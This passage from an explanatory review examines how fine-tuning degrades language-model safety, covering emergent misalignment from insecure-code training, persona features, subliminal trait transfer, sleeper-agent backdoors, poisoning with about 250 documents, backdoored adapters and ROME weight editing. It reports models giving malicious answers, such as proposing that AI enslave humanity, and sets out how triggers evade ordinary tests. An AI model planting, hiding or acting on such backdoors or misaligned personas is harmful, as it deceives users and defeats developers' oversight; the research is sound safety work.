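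The proof also has a gap. The quadratic formula for the refusal loss is an approximation, and its error can grow as the cube of the distance travelled, and so as t³, which is larger than t⁴ at short times. For example, a lower bound of t⁴ − 0.1t³ is negative until t reaches 0.1, so it gives no information before then. At longer times the expansion of the path becomes inaccurate. The law therefore requires an intermediate period in which the fourth-power term is the larger one and the approximations still hold, and the paper doesn't prove that such a period exists. The model with two weights avoids this problem only because its refusal loss depends only on v.

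The damage that Springer and colleagues call "structurally inevitable" is inevitable only where their conditions hold. They confirmed the first condition, that a few directions dominate, in the models they examined. They could not measure the bending term, because calculating it for a language model takes too much computation. Their main experiment fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and measured how much the final weight change overlapped with the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, the overlap was generally larger for the datasets that did more damage, with one clear exception, but adapters showed no such pattern. These measurements don't test how the damage grows over time.

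Some of their harmfulness scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, show how much the outcome depends on the model:

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, adapter | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, adapter | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 random instructions | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
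| 100 harmful answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Fine-tuning on the mathematics problems seriously damaged the Qwen model but did very little damage to the Llama model. The paper states that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of the Llama model's harmfulness scores are slightly below the starting value.

Harmful examples push directly at the sensitive weights, so the drift should grow in proportion to t and the loss as t², which means the loss should quadruple between steps two and four. In Qi and colleagues' step-by-step figures for harmful data, the attack success rate had risen by 20.9 points after two steps and by 74.9 after four, a factor of 3.6. The match is weak evidence, since a success rate is a different quantity from the loss and can't exceed 100%. On harmless data, most of the damage had happened by the first measurement, at ten steps, so any fourth-power phase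 would have been over by then.

### Late layers and the routing account

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety training mainly teaches a model to link its recognition of a harmful request to a refusal. Fine-tuning breaks that link near the output but leaves the recognition in place.

The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They gave some copies extra safety training, on either 256 or about 10,000 examples, until those copies refused every test request. They then fine-tuned each copy, with or without the extra training, on harmless instructions. The table gives attack success rates.

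| Model and extra safety examples | Before | 100 harmless examples, all weights | 100 harmless examples, adapter | 5,000 harmless examples, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama, 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama, about 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, none | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, 256 | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
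| Qwen, about 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

Extra safety training gave little protection against full fine-tuning, which can change all the weights. Fine-tuning with adapters did much less damage at first, although in TamperBench it did about as much as full fine-tuning when the data was harmful.

Other researchers had blamed the loss of refusals on a minority of harmless examples whose gradients resemble those of harmful ones. To test this, Guo and colleagues used two ranking methods to choose the 100 examples with the least resemblance, and compared them with 100 random examples on the three Llama versions. The selected data did less harm in five of the six comparisons, with an average attack success rate of 60% against 74% for random data, although Guo and colleagues describe the damage as comparable. Every selected set still pushed the rate above 52%, so the choice of data affects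 how much is lost, but conflicting examples aren't necessary for a collapse. We would expect the same from Springer and colleagues' theory, since it concerns data with almost no initial conflict.

Guo and colleagues estimated how sharply the probability of a refusal responds to changes in each layer's weights, to find where the change happened. Safety training had reduced this sensitivity about a hundredfold in most layers. After training on 100 harmless examples, it fell further in the middle layers but rose by a factor of 11.2 in the last one. In a comparison model trained on science questions, the last layer's sensitivity for correct answers rose by a factor of only 1.2.

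These figures may be a result of the model losing its refusals rather than an explanation for it. The researchers computed sensitivity from squared gradients on a fixed refusal, and those gradients shrink as the model gives the refusal a higher probability. If the refusal's first token has a probability of 0.99, the gradient for its score is −0.01. At a probability of 0.5, the gradient is −0.5, and its square is 2,500 times as large. A model that has stopped refusing will therefore tend to have a higher measured sensitivity, whatever made it stop. This effect wouldn't explain why the rise is confined to the last layers, so the location of the rise is better evidence than its size.

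They also examined the model's internal states at the point where it produces the first word of its reply, converting each layer's state into word scores as if that layer were the last. In the fine-tuned model, the score for refusal words still rose through the layers, but the score for compliant openings rose earlier and ended higher. Copying the original model's final-layer state into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. That result is nearly guaranteed, because only a rescaling and one matrix multiplication separate the final state from the word scores. Copying states at earlier layers restored less, which is more informative because it implies that later layers were still turning the reply towards compliance.

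Refusals also came back easily. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate down to 0%, and after training on 5,000, 50 were enough. Starting the reply with a refusal phrase, with no retraining, cut the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama version and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's knowledge of what to refuse had survived. The refusal phrase is poor evidence for that, because it worked just as well on base models without safety training. Better evidence comes from Cao and colleagues, who found that fine-tuned models still represent harmful and harmless requests differently.

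The claim that ordinary abilities suffer much less than refusals holds better for Qwen than for Llama. Qwen's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 74.3% for the released model to 69.7% after fine-tuning on 100 examples. Llama's score fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, a loss of about a fifth, so the damage extended beyond refusals. Both models are moderate in size, and the results may not apply to much larger ones.

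### Compatible accounts and deciding tests

Shallow safety training locates the change in the first words of a reply, and the routing account locates it in the last layers of the network. The two fit together well because Guo and colleagues took their internal measurements at the point where the model picks its first word. Jain and colleagues also found the clearest separation between safe and unsafe requests in deep layers. The safety basin is compatible with both accounts, since a model whose refusals depend on a few directions will keep refusing after most random changes but stop after a small change in the wrong direction.

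The fourth-power law and the routing account are harder to reconcile. In the law, the sensitive directions exist from the start and training curves into them. In the routing account, safety training leaves refusals relatively insensitive to small changes, and fine-tuning gradually makes the last layers fragile. Both papers find that a few directions dominate, so they could be describing the same collapse, but their explanations differ on how it happens and partly on where. Guo and colleagues point to the late layers' feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately. Springer and colleagues report in an appendix that the fine-tuning changes overlapped most with the sensitive directions in two of the attention matrices.

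A researcher could test the fourth-power law by fine-tuning a model on harmless data, saving the weights after every early step, and measuring how much the loss changes on a fixed set of refusals. Loss is useful here because it changes smoothly where a success rate jumps. If the law holds, a log-log plot of this change against time would be a line with a slope of 4, or a slope of 2 if the data pushes directly at the sensitive weights. Neither paper reports such a curve.

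Guo and colleagues copied only internal states, so finding where the damage lies requires an experiment on weights. Researchers could restore the original late feed-forward matrices in a fine-tuned model, check whether it refuses again, and then do the same with the attention matrices. The routing account is right about the location if the late matrices alone restore most refusals. If refusals return only when matrices throughout the network are restored, the damage is more widely spread.

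The quick recovery result also needs a control. Ten safety examples might restore refusals because the fine-tuned model still holds most of what it learned in safety training, or because any capable model can learn to refuse from ten examples. Training a base model on the same ten examples would distinguish these explanations. If the base model learned just as fast, quick recovery would not be evidence that any safety training had survived.

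## Unwanted behaviour that fine-tuning can add

Fine-tuning can add behaviour that neither the user nor the trainer requested, whereas a model that has only lost its refusals gives harmful help only to people who ask for it. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning can also add a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears in the input. Backdoors are usually planted on purpose.

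### Insecure code and its controls

The training examples paired ordinary programming requests with flawed code. Users had not asked for the flaws, and the replies didn't mention them. *Nature* published the journal version in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, the original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned model did so more than 80% of the time. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a chosen set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original. Its answer to one philosophical question was that AI should enslave humanity.

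The set had eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly. A judge model gives each answer separate scores from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer normally counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. None of the questions is a harmful request, so the test measures something different from lost refusals. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also gave emergently misaligned models the harmful requests in StrongREJECT and saw no strong effect, as reported in *An Emergent Mirage*.

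The figure of 20% depends heavily on the choice of questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues selected the eight questions behind it afterwards, because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions registered in advance, the rate was 6%. Weighting all 56 questions equally gives 8%.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). One kept the programming requests but answered them with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned.

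The teaching control used the same replies as the original data, so it would also have made the model malicious if insecure code alone were enough. The effect must therefore depend on what a reply implies about its writer. Someone who gives a teacher the flawed example they asked for is helping, while someone who gives the same code to a customer who did not ask for the flaw is deceiving them.

### A character already in the model

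The main explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of speaker, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad replies then strengthens a character that would plausibly give them, so the model also takes on that character's other habits.

As a toy example, suppose a model's replies come from a mixture of two characters, an honest assistant with a weight of 99% and a malicious one with a weight of 1%. The honest character puts an unrequested flaw in its code 1% of the time, and the malicious one does so 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each flawed reply multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 90. The odds start at 1 to 99, so the malicious character's probability is 48% after one example and 99% after two. If the user asks for flawed code, both characters supply it about equally often, and the odds barely change. Gradient descent can also make the flawed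 replies more probable by strengthening the malicious character, although it doesn't apply Bayes' rule.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates the model's activations h as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

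h ≈ Σ aᵢdᵢ

Each direction dᵢ is called a feature, and aᵢ measures how active it is. Only a few features are active at a time, so a researcher can guess what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice and selected 1,000 of the dictionary's 2.1 million features based on how much their activity had increased. They then tested each selected feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations.

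The researchers selected ten features that strongly controlled misalignment. Adding one of these made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made misaligned models behave better. The most effective, which they call the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and several others are active on sarcasm. Among the models in the study, the change in the toxic persona's activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one.

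Subtracting a villain's way of speaking is a more informative test than adding it. Adding it might make any model sound like a villain, but subtracting it would do little to reduce misbehaviour that fine-tuning had caused in some unrelated way.

Training on incorrect advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects, rather than code, also caused misalignment. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

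A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, so removing safety training can't be the whole cause. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers also made the reasoning model o3-mini broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written example, which suggests that the model could easily develop the broad misbehaviour from what it already knew. In their written reasoning, some of the models trained this way mentioned taking on another persona.

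In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening individual features in aligned models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and adjusting them in misaligned models returned the rate almost to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

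Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that a model takes on an evil character. They measured how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt in the model's activations before the harmful fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the training data tended to draw more evil answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil answers. They reported the layer with the best correlation for each combination, so the figure somewhat overstates the correlation, although the pattern held across many layers.

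In another experiment, the researchers rewrote medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Changing the format cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%. They also compared the directions in activation space that separated misaligned answers from aligned ones in the Olmo model. The directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical, but the similarity between those for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

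These results count against the idea that a single switch turns any model evil. They fit better with a looser version of the persona account, in which different training data strengthens different characters, and each character appears mainly in contexts that resemble its training data. Wang and colleagues had already found that training on insecure code activated a different mix of features than training on bad advice did, and that the resulting models misbehaved differently.

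### Differences between models

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They trained separate copies of each model on secure and insecure code, then compared them on 240 unfinished sentences that didn't invite a harmful ending. GPT-4o became misaligned again. Of the open-weight models, only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion weights, and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both training runs. Three others did in one run, and the remaining seven did in neither. Larger models tended to be more affected, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and misalignment.

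A broader comparison found no clear link with size. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. If a behaviour's rate was r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, their measure of the shift is

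Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 60% to 77% uses up 17 of the 40 points available, so the shift is 0.425.

| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception | Change in ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
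| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

Models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no shift, so the bad answers caused it. Part of Ministral's high score may reflect lost ability. The adapter could change the attention weights in only 16 of Qwen3.8-27B's 64 layers, so that model's near-zero score may not mean that its values are unusually stable.

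The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Domingues and colleagues tested models with at most 70 billion weights, and fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' eight questions. Schreiber and Goldstein also found little consistent effect from insecure code below 200 billion weights. Other datasets, such as bad advice, had much stronger effects on the smaller models. Some disagreement remains, because Schreiber and Goldstein found an even stronger correlation with model size, 0.90, when they used medical data.

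A model can also score zero on the eight questions despite having changed. Fine-tuning on insecure code still increased discrimination by 0.18 on the scale used by Domingues and colleagues. They compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions, and in 68% of the pairs at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. The eight questions give a reasonable estimate of how much a model has changed overall, but a company worried about deception would need a separate test for it.

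### Repairs that hide the problem

Early results suggested that emergent misalignment was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Fine-tuning it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the score to 0.5%.

Rao and colleagues got a similar result at first. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad financial advice and then on good advice. Forty good examples sharply reduced misalignment, and training on more bad advice did not bring it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the repaired model again. They tested only one model, but their experiments show that a quick repair can depend on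 a superficial feature of the data.

Stopping training early is another option. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model several times during training and looked for the last version with no significant misalignment. In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, that version had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-code task. Early stopping therefore works when the model learns the task before it becomes misaligned, but they found the two harder to separate with medical data. An early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B also behaved much like the fully trained model when the researchers used adversarial prompts, so it was already partly misaligned.

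Dubiński and colleagues found the same problem with other repairs. In one case, they mixed insecure code with ordinary, well-behaved chat examples and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixture. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions at most 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 at most 2.1%. When the same questions were formatted to resemble the programming data, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%.

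This is called conditional misalignment. It also appeared after training on recipes that were harmless except for one class, which contained poisonous ingredients. The model behaved normally on general questions but gave some misaligned answers to questions on a theme related to the bad recipes. Training on well-behaved examples after the insecure code reduced the behaviour more than mixing them in with the code, but neither removed it completely. After 10,000 well-behaved examples, GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions in the coding format, about ten times the rate on the standard questions.

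The same test makes the teaching control less convincing for GPT-4.1. After training on insecure code that users had requested for a legitimate purpose, the model did well on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question had a similar educational framing. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%. Including a legitimate purpose in the training requests clearly reduces the effect, but GPT-4.1 also seems to have learned to misbehave when a question has that framing.

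A related repair, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour look requested. It reduced misalignment on ordinary questions, but the instruction could bring the behaviour back, as could some harmless instructions with similar wording. This problem was usually smaller when a model trained on answers it had generated itself.

Internal features can reveal a change that the standard questions miss. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although measured misalignment was still zero. With 5% insecure code, Dubiński and colleagues found misaligned answers by asking questions in the coding format. If a model shows no misalignment after good data is mixed in, the reason may therefore be only that the test questions were too different from the bad examples.

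### Subliminal learning

Removing bad examples works only if someone can recognise them. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a case where that may be impossible. They gave one model, the teacher, a preference for a particular animal and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out any reference to the animal and trained a second model, the student, on the numbers. The student acquired the preference too, an effect the researchers called subliminal learning.

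*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the original explanation of subliminal learning, which requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. For example, a toy model might have two weights, u and v, that both start at zero. Its output on a number task is u + v, and its preference for owls is v. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises v to 1, which also changes its number output to 1.

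A student whose weights start at zero learns to match the number output. Both weights contribute equally to that output, so gradient descent raises each to 0.5. The student's preference for owls is then 0.5, although it was trained only on numbers. In another model, the number output might not depend on the weight for owls, and the same data would then not change the preference.

The general argument is similar. Let Δ be a small change in the teacher's weights, and J the matrix of rates at which the outputs on the training text respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs move by about JΔ. If the student starts from the teacher's original weights and minimises the squared difference in outputs, its first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

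Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. Whatever the training text is about, the student's first step can't move against the teacher's change. The argument doesn't guarantee that a given trait will transfer, and it doesn't apply if the student starts somewhere else.

Tang and colleagues used small base models from the Pythia and OLMo families to test the effect of the teacher and student starting from the same model. They trained control students on numbers from an unbiased model, then counted how often a student of a biased teacher favoured the teacher's preferred animal more than every control did.

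| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer can therefore happen without a shared starting point, but it was rarer and far weaker than with one. Most of these models had only 160 million weights, and the measured trait was the probability of naming an animal, so the percentages may not apply to large chat models.

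The numbers look meaningless but contain a statistical signal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work by Schrodi and colleagues showing that most of the transfer depends on a few tokens, at positions where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens. Tang and colleagues found that matching only how often the teacher used each number preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models, but 5% to 36% in OLMo models. But in Cloud and colleagues' experiments, shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) treats this as evidence that the teacher acts almost like a random network, and that only a very similar network could trace its output patterns back to the trait.

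Models can pass on more than animal preferences this way. Schreiber and Goldstein note that Cloud and colleagues also transmitted misalignment, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* reports that other researchers have transmitted backdoors. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student trained only on its own answers also acquired a hidden trait, from the scores that a judge model gave those answers. The researchers detected no transfer when they gave the same trait to a judge built on a different model.

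Developers often train models on the outputs of other models, so a trait could pass through several generations. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) tracked seven traits through such chains. When the first student model acquired a trait, it usually weakened slowly or held steady in later models. A developer would need to know which model produced the data, since reading the data might not reveal the trait.

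### Backdoors and attempts to remove them

Conditional misalignment resembles a backdoor that nobody planted. In a deliberate backdoor, an attacker chooses both the trigger and the response. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes the trigger as a rule τ that turns an ordinary prompt x into an altered prompt τ(x). If θ′ are the changed weights and ŷ is the attacker's chosen response, a successful backdoor meets two conditions:

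on τ(x), the model with weights θ′ produces ŷ

on x, the model with weights θ′ behaves normally

The attack therefore combines a change to the weights with a later change to the input. Li and colleagues note in their survey that a trigger can be a broad pattern in the input rather than a fixed piece of text.

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) tested whether safety training would remove backdoors. The researchers trained models to write secure code normally but insert exploitable flaws when a trigger was present, and the backdoors persisted through safety training. The researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so the study doesn't show that models develop them on their own.

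A likely reason backdoors can survive safety training is that safety examples rarely contain the trigger. A backdoored model already answers ordinary prompts well, so its loss on them is low and the gradients are small. Training is then unlikely to make large changes to the weights that matter only when the trigger appears.

Later work was more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites targeted latent adversarial training, which simulates attacks on a model's internal activations. It improved backdoor removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger. The method in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* changes the weights so that the model answers a triggered prompt as if the trigger were absent, but it assumes that the defender already knows the trigger. It could help a company remove a backdoor it has found, but a company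 that only suspects one must first find the trigger or use another method.

### The number of poisoned examples

An attacker who can't edit a model directly can try to plant a backdoor by adding bad examples to its training data. Earlier studies usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to attack. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of bad examples mattered much more than the percentage. Their two main sets of experiments support different parts of this claim.

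In the first set, they pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They planted a harmless behaviour, which was to produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. They measured this by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 100 means the text is as hard to predict as a random choice among 100 equally likely tokens. They counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

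The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.00016% of the 13-billion-weight model's training data. An attacker who needed 0.1% of that data would have to supply 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the same average length.

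The second set of experiments used fine-tuning to teach a more dangerous behaviour. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack's success rate still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Without the trigger, the Llama model continued to refuse harmful requests, and its scores on standard tests of ability hardly changed.

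The figure of 250 comes only from the pretraining experiments and applies to producing gibberish, so it isn't an estimate of how many examples an attacker would need to remove refusals by fine-tuning. The fine-tuning experiments varied the amount of clean data but didn't compare a range of model sizes. None of the experiments tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the later training that turns a base model into a chat model. In a separate experiment on a 6.9-billion-weight model, continued training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages.

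Diluting the bad examples with clean ones therefore affects emergent misalignment and backdoors differently. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, emergent misalignment appeared on ordinary questions only when at least a quarter of the health examples, or three quarters of the code examples, were bad. Clean examples counteract the bad ones there because both affect the model's answers to ordinary questions. Clean examples without a backdoor's trigger give the model little information about how to respond to the trigger, which probably explains why adding more of them has so little effect on the backdoor. This explanation also fits the results of Dubiński and colleagues, in which clean data suppressed misalignment on ordinary questions but left it in contexts that resembled the bad examples.

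### Shared adapters and checkpoints

A backdoor spreads most easily when people reuse someone else's trained weights. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that public sites host hundreds of thousands of user-made adapters. People often merge one into a base model and deploy the result after only a quick check. The same paper shows that poisoned training data can reliably put a backdoor in an adapter. Everyone who uses that adapter gets the backdoor, even if their own training data and base model are clean.

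A complete checkpoint can pass on a backdoor in the same way, and further fine-tuning by the recipient may not remove it. Merging an adapter into the base model makes the source of the behaviour harder to identify, because a user who has only the combined weights can't detach the adapter to see whether the behaviour disappears. A backdoor could also spread less visibly through subliminal learning, where a model trained on a backdoored model's outputs inherits the behaviour without sharing any file with it.

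Li and colleagues found that, in models with 1 to 4 billion weights, a backdoor trained in one language failed completely in others, although earlier studies had reported that such backdoors could work almost perfectly across languages. They also found that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another. A supplier's claim to have cleaned the training data, for example, would be little evidence that the base model had no backdoor already.

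Ordinary tests miss backdoors because they measure the model without the trigger. In TamperBench's terms, the harmfulness score h(θ′) on a fixed set of requests can equal h(θ) even if the model would comply with every one of those requests once the trigger was added. Running more ordinary tests doesn't help much. As a toy example, suppose the trigger is one of the 125 trillion possible sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A million random prompts with 100 sequences each would cover at most 100 million of them, so the chance of including the trigger is less than one in a million.

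Real prompts aren't random, and a trigger made of common words would turn up sooner. But a prompt that only resembles the trigger may not activate it. The search method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found prompts related to the triggers of two backdoored models, but none of them set off the hidden behaviour. The researchers could still use them to tell roughly what kind of input to investigate.

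Some defences therefore look for signs of a backdoor other than its exact trigger. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) is designed for suspect adapters and uses the direction in a model's activations associated with refusal. It aims to suppress unsafe replies to triggered prompts while keeping the adapter useful for its ordinary task. Microsoft's scanner instead tries to reconstruct the trigger. It detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

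## Direct edits to weights without training

A supplier can add a backdoor to a checkpoint without training. Anyone who has the weights can calculate which values to change and overwrite them, a technique called model editing. Researchers developed it mainly to correct wrong or outdated facts without retraining, so most of the evidence about its precision comes from edits to harmless facts. An attacker who can disturb a computer's memory may also be able to alter the weights without changing the file.

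### Facts as keys and values

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where a model recalls a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL, an early model with 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 factual statements, such as one placing the Space Needle in Seattle. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Keeping the noise but restoring one internal state, in layer 15 at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. The feed-forward matrices contributed much more to this recovery than attention did.

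The researchers therefore treated one feed-forward matrix, W, as a store of pairs. A key k is a list of numbers representing the subject, and Wk is the value, or what the layer recalls about it. To attach a new value v\* to a subject with key k\*, their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), replaces W with

W + (v\* − Wk\*)aᵀ / (a·k\*)

The first bracket is the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the layer currently outputs. The vector a controls how much the edit affects other subjects. The added matrix is a column vector times a row vector, so it has the same form as a rank-1 adapter.

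As a toy example, let the value for Seattle be (1, 0) and the value for Paris be (0, 1). The key for the Space Needle is (1, 0), and the key for Pike Place Market, also in Seattle, is (0.6, 0.8). The edit should move only the Space Needle to Paris, so the gap between its new value and its old one is (−1, 1).

| Matrix | Its two rows | Space Needle | Pike Place Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0.5) and (0, 0) | (1, 0), Seattle | (1, 0), Seattle |
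| Edited with a = (1, 0) | (0, 0.5) and (1, 0) | (0, 1), Paris | (0.4, 0.6), closer to Paris |
| Edited with a = (1, −0.5) | (0, 1) and (1, −0.5) | (0, 1), Paris | (0.8, 0.2), closer to Seattle |

Both edits change the model's location for the Space Needle, but the first also changes its location for the market. In general, another key k receives a share (a·k)/(a·k\*) of the change. For the market's key, this share is 0.6 in the first edit and 0.2 in the second. ROME chooses a = C⁻¹k\*, where C records how keys vary together in a sample of Wikipedia text. This choice disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible overall. The second edit in the table uses a C with rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1).

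ROME does use optimisation to find v\*, a layer output that makes the model answer "Paris". But the weights stay fixed during that search, and the formula then changes them in one step.

### Precision on a single fact

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements to which the model initially assigned a low probability. These are the results for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on 2,000 statements. An answer counts as changed if the new answer became more probable than the old one.

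| Method | Answer changed | Changed in paraphrases too | Neighbouring facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model give the new answer for nearly every similar subject. Limiting the size of the weight changes protected those subjects, but the new fact then often failed to carry over to other wordings. ROME largely avoided both problems. However, the comparison disadvantages fine-tuning because the researchers trained on one statement at a time, without examples of what should stay the same.

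In one experiment, researchers edited GPT-2 XL to change the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The model then described him as a physician in several contexts, but still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in physics. Each edit works in only one direction. A model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

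### Damage from many edits

ROME's small side effects add up. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, applied up to 1,000 edits in a row to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. At first, new edits succeeded almost every time, but the models gradually lost earlier edits, made more mistakes about related facts and got worse at other language tasks. Somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit would disable the model, erasing nearly all the earlier edits and leaving it unable to do the other tasks. These disabling edits moved the edited layer's weights about 400 times as far from their original values as normal edits did.

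*Rebuilding ROME* (2024) describes a revised version of the method that avoids the sudden collapse. The revised version preserved GPT-J's performance on other tasks through a long series of edits, although individual edits succeeded slightly less often.

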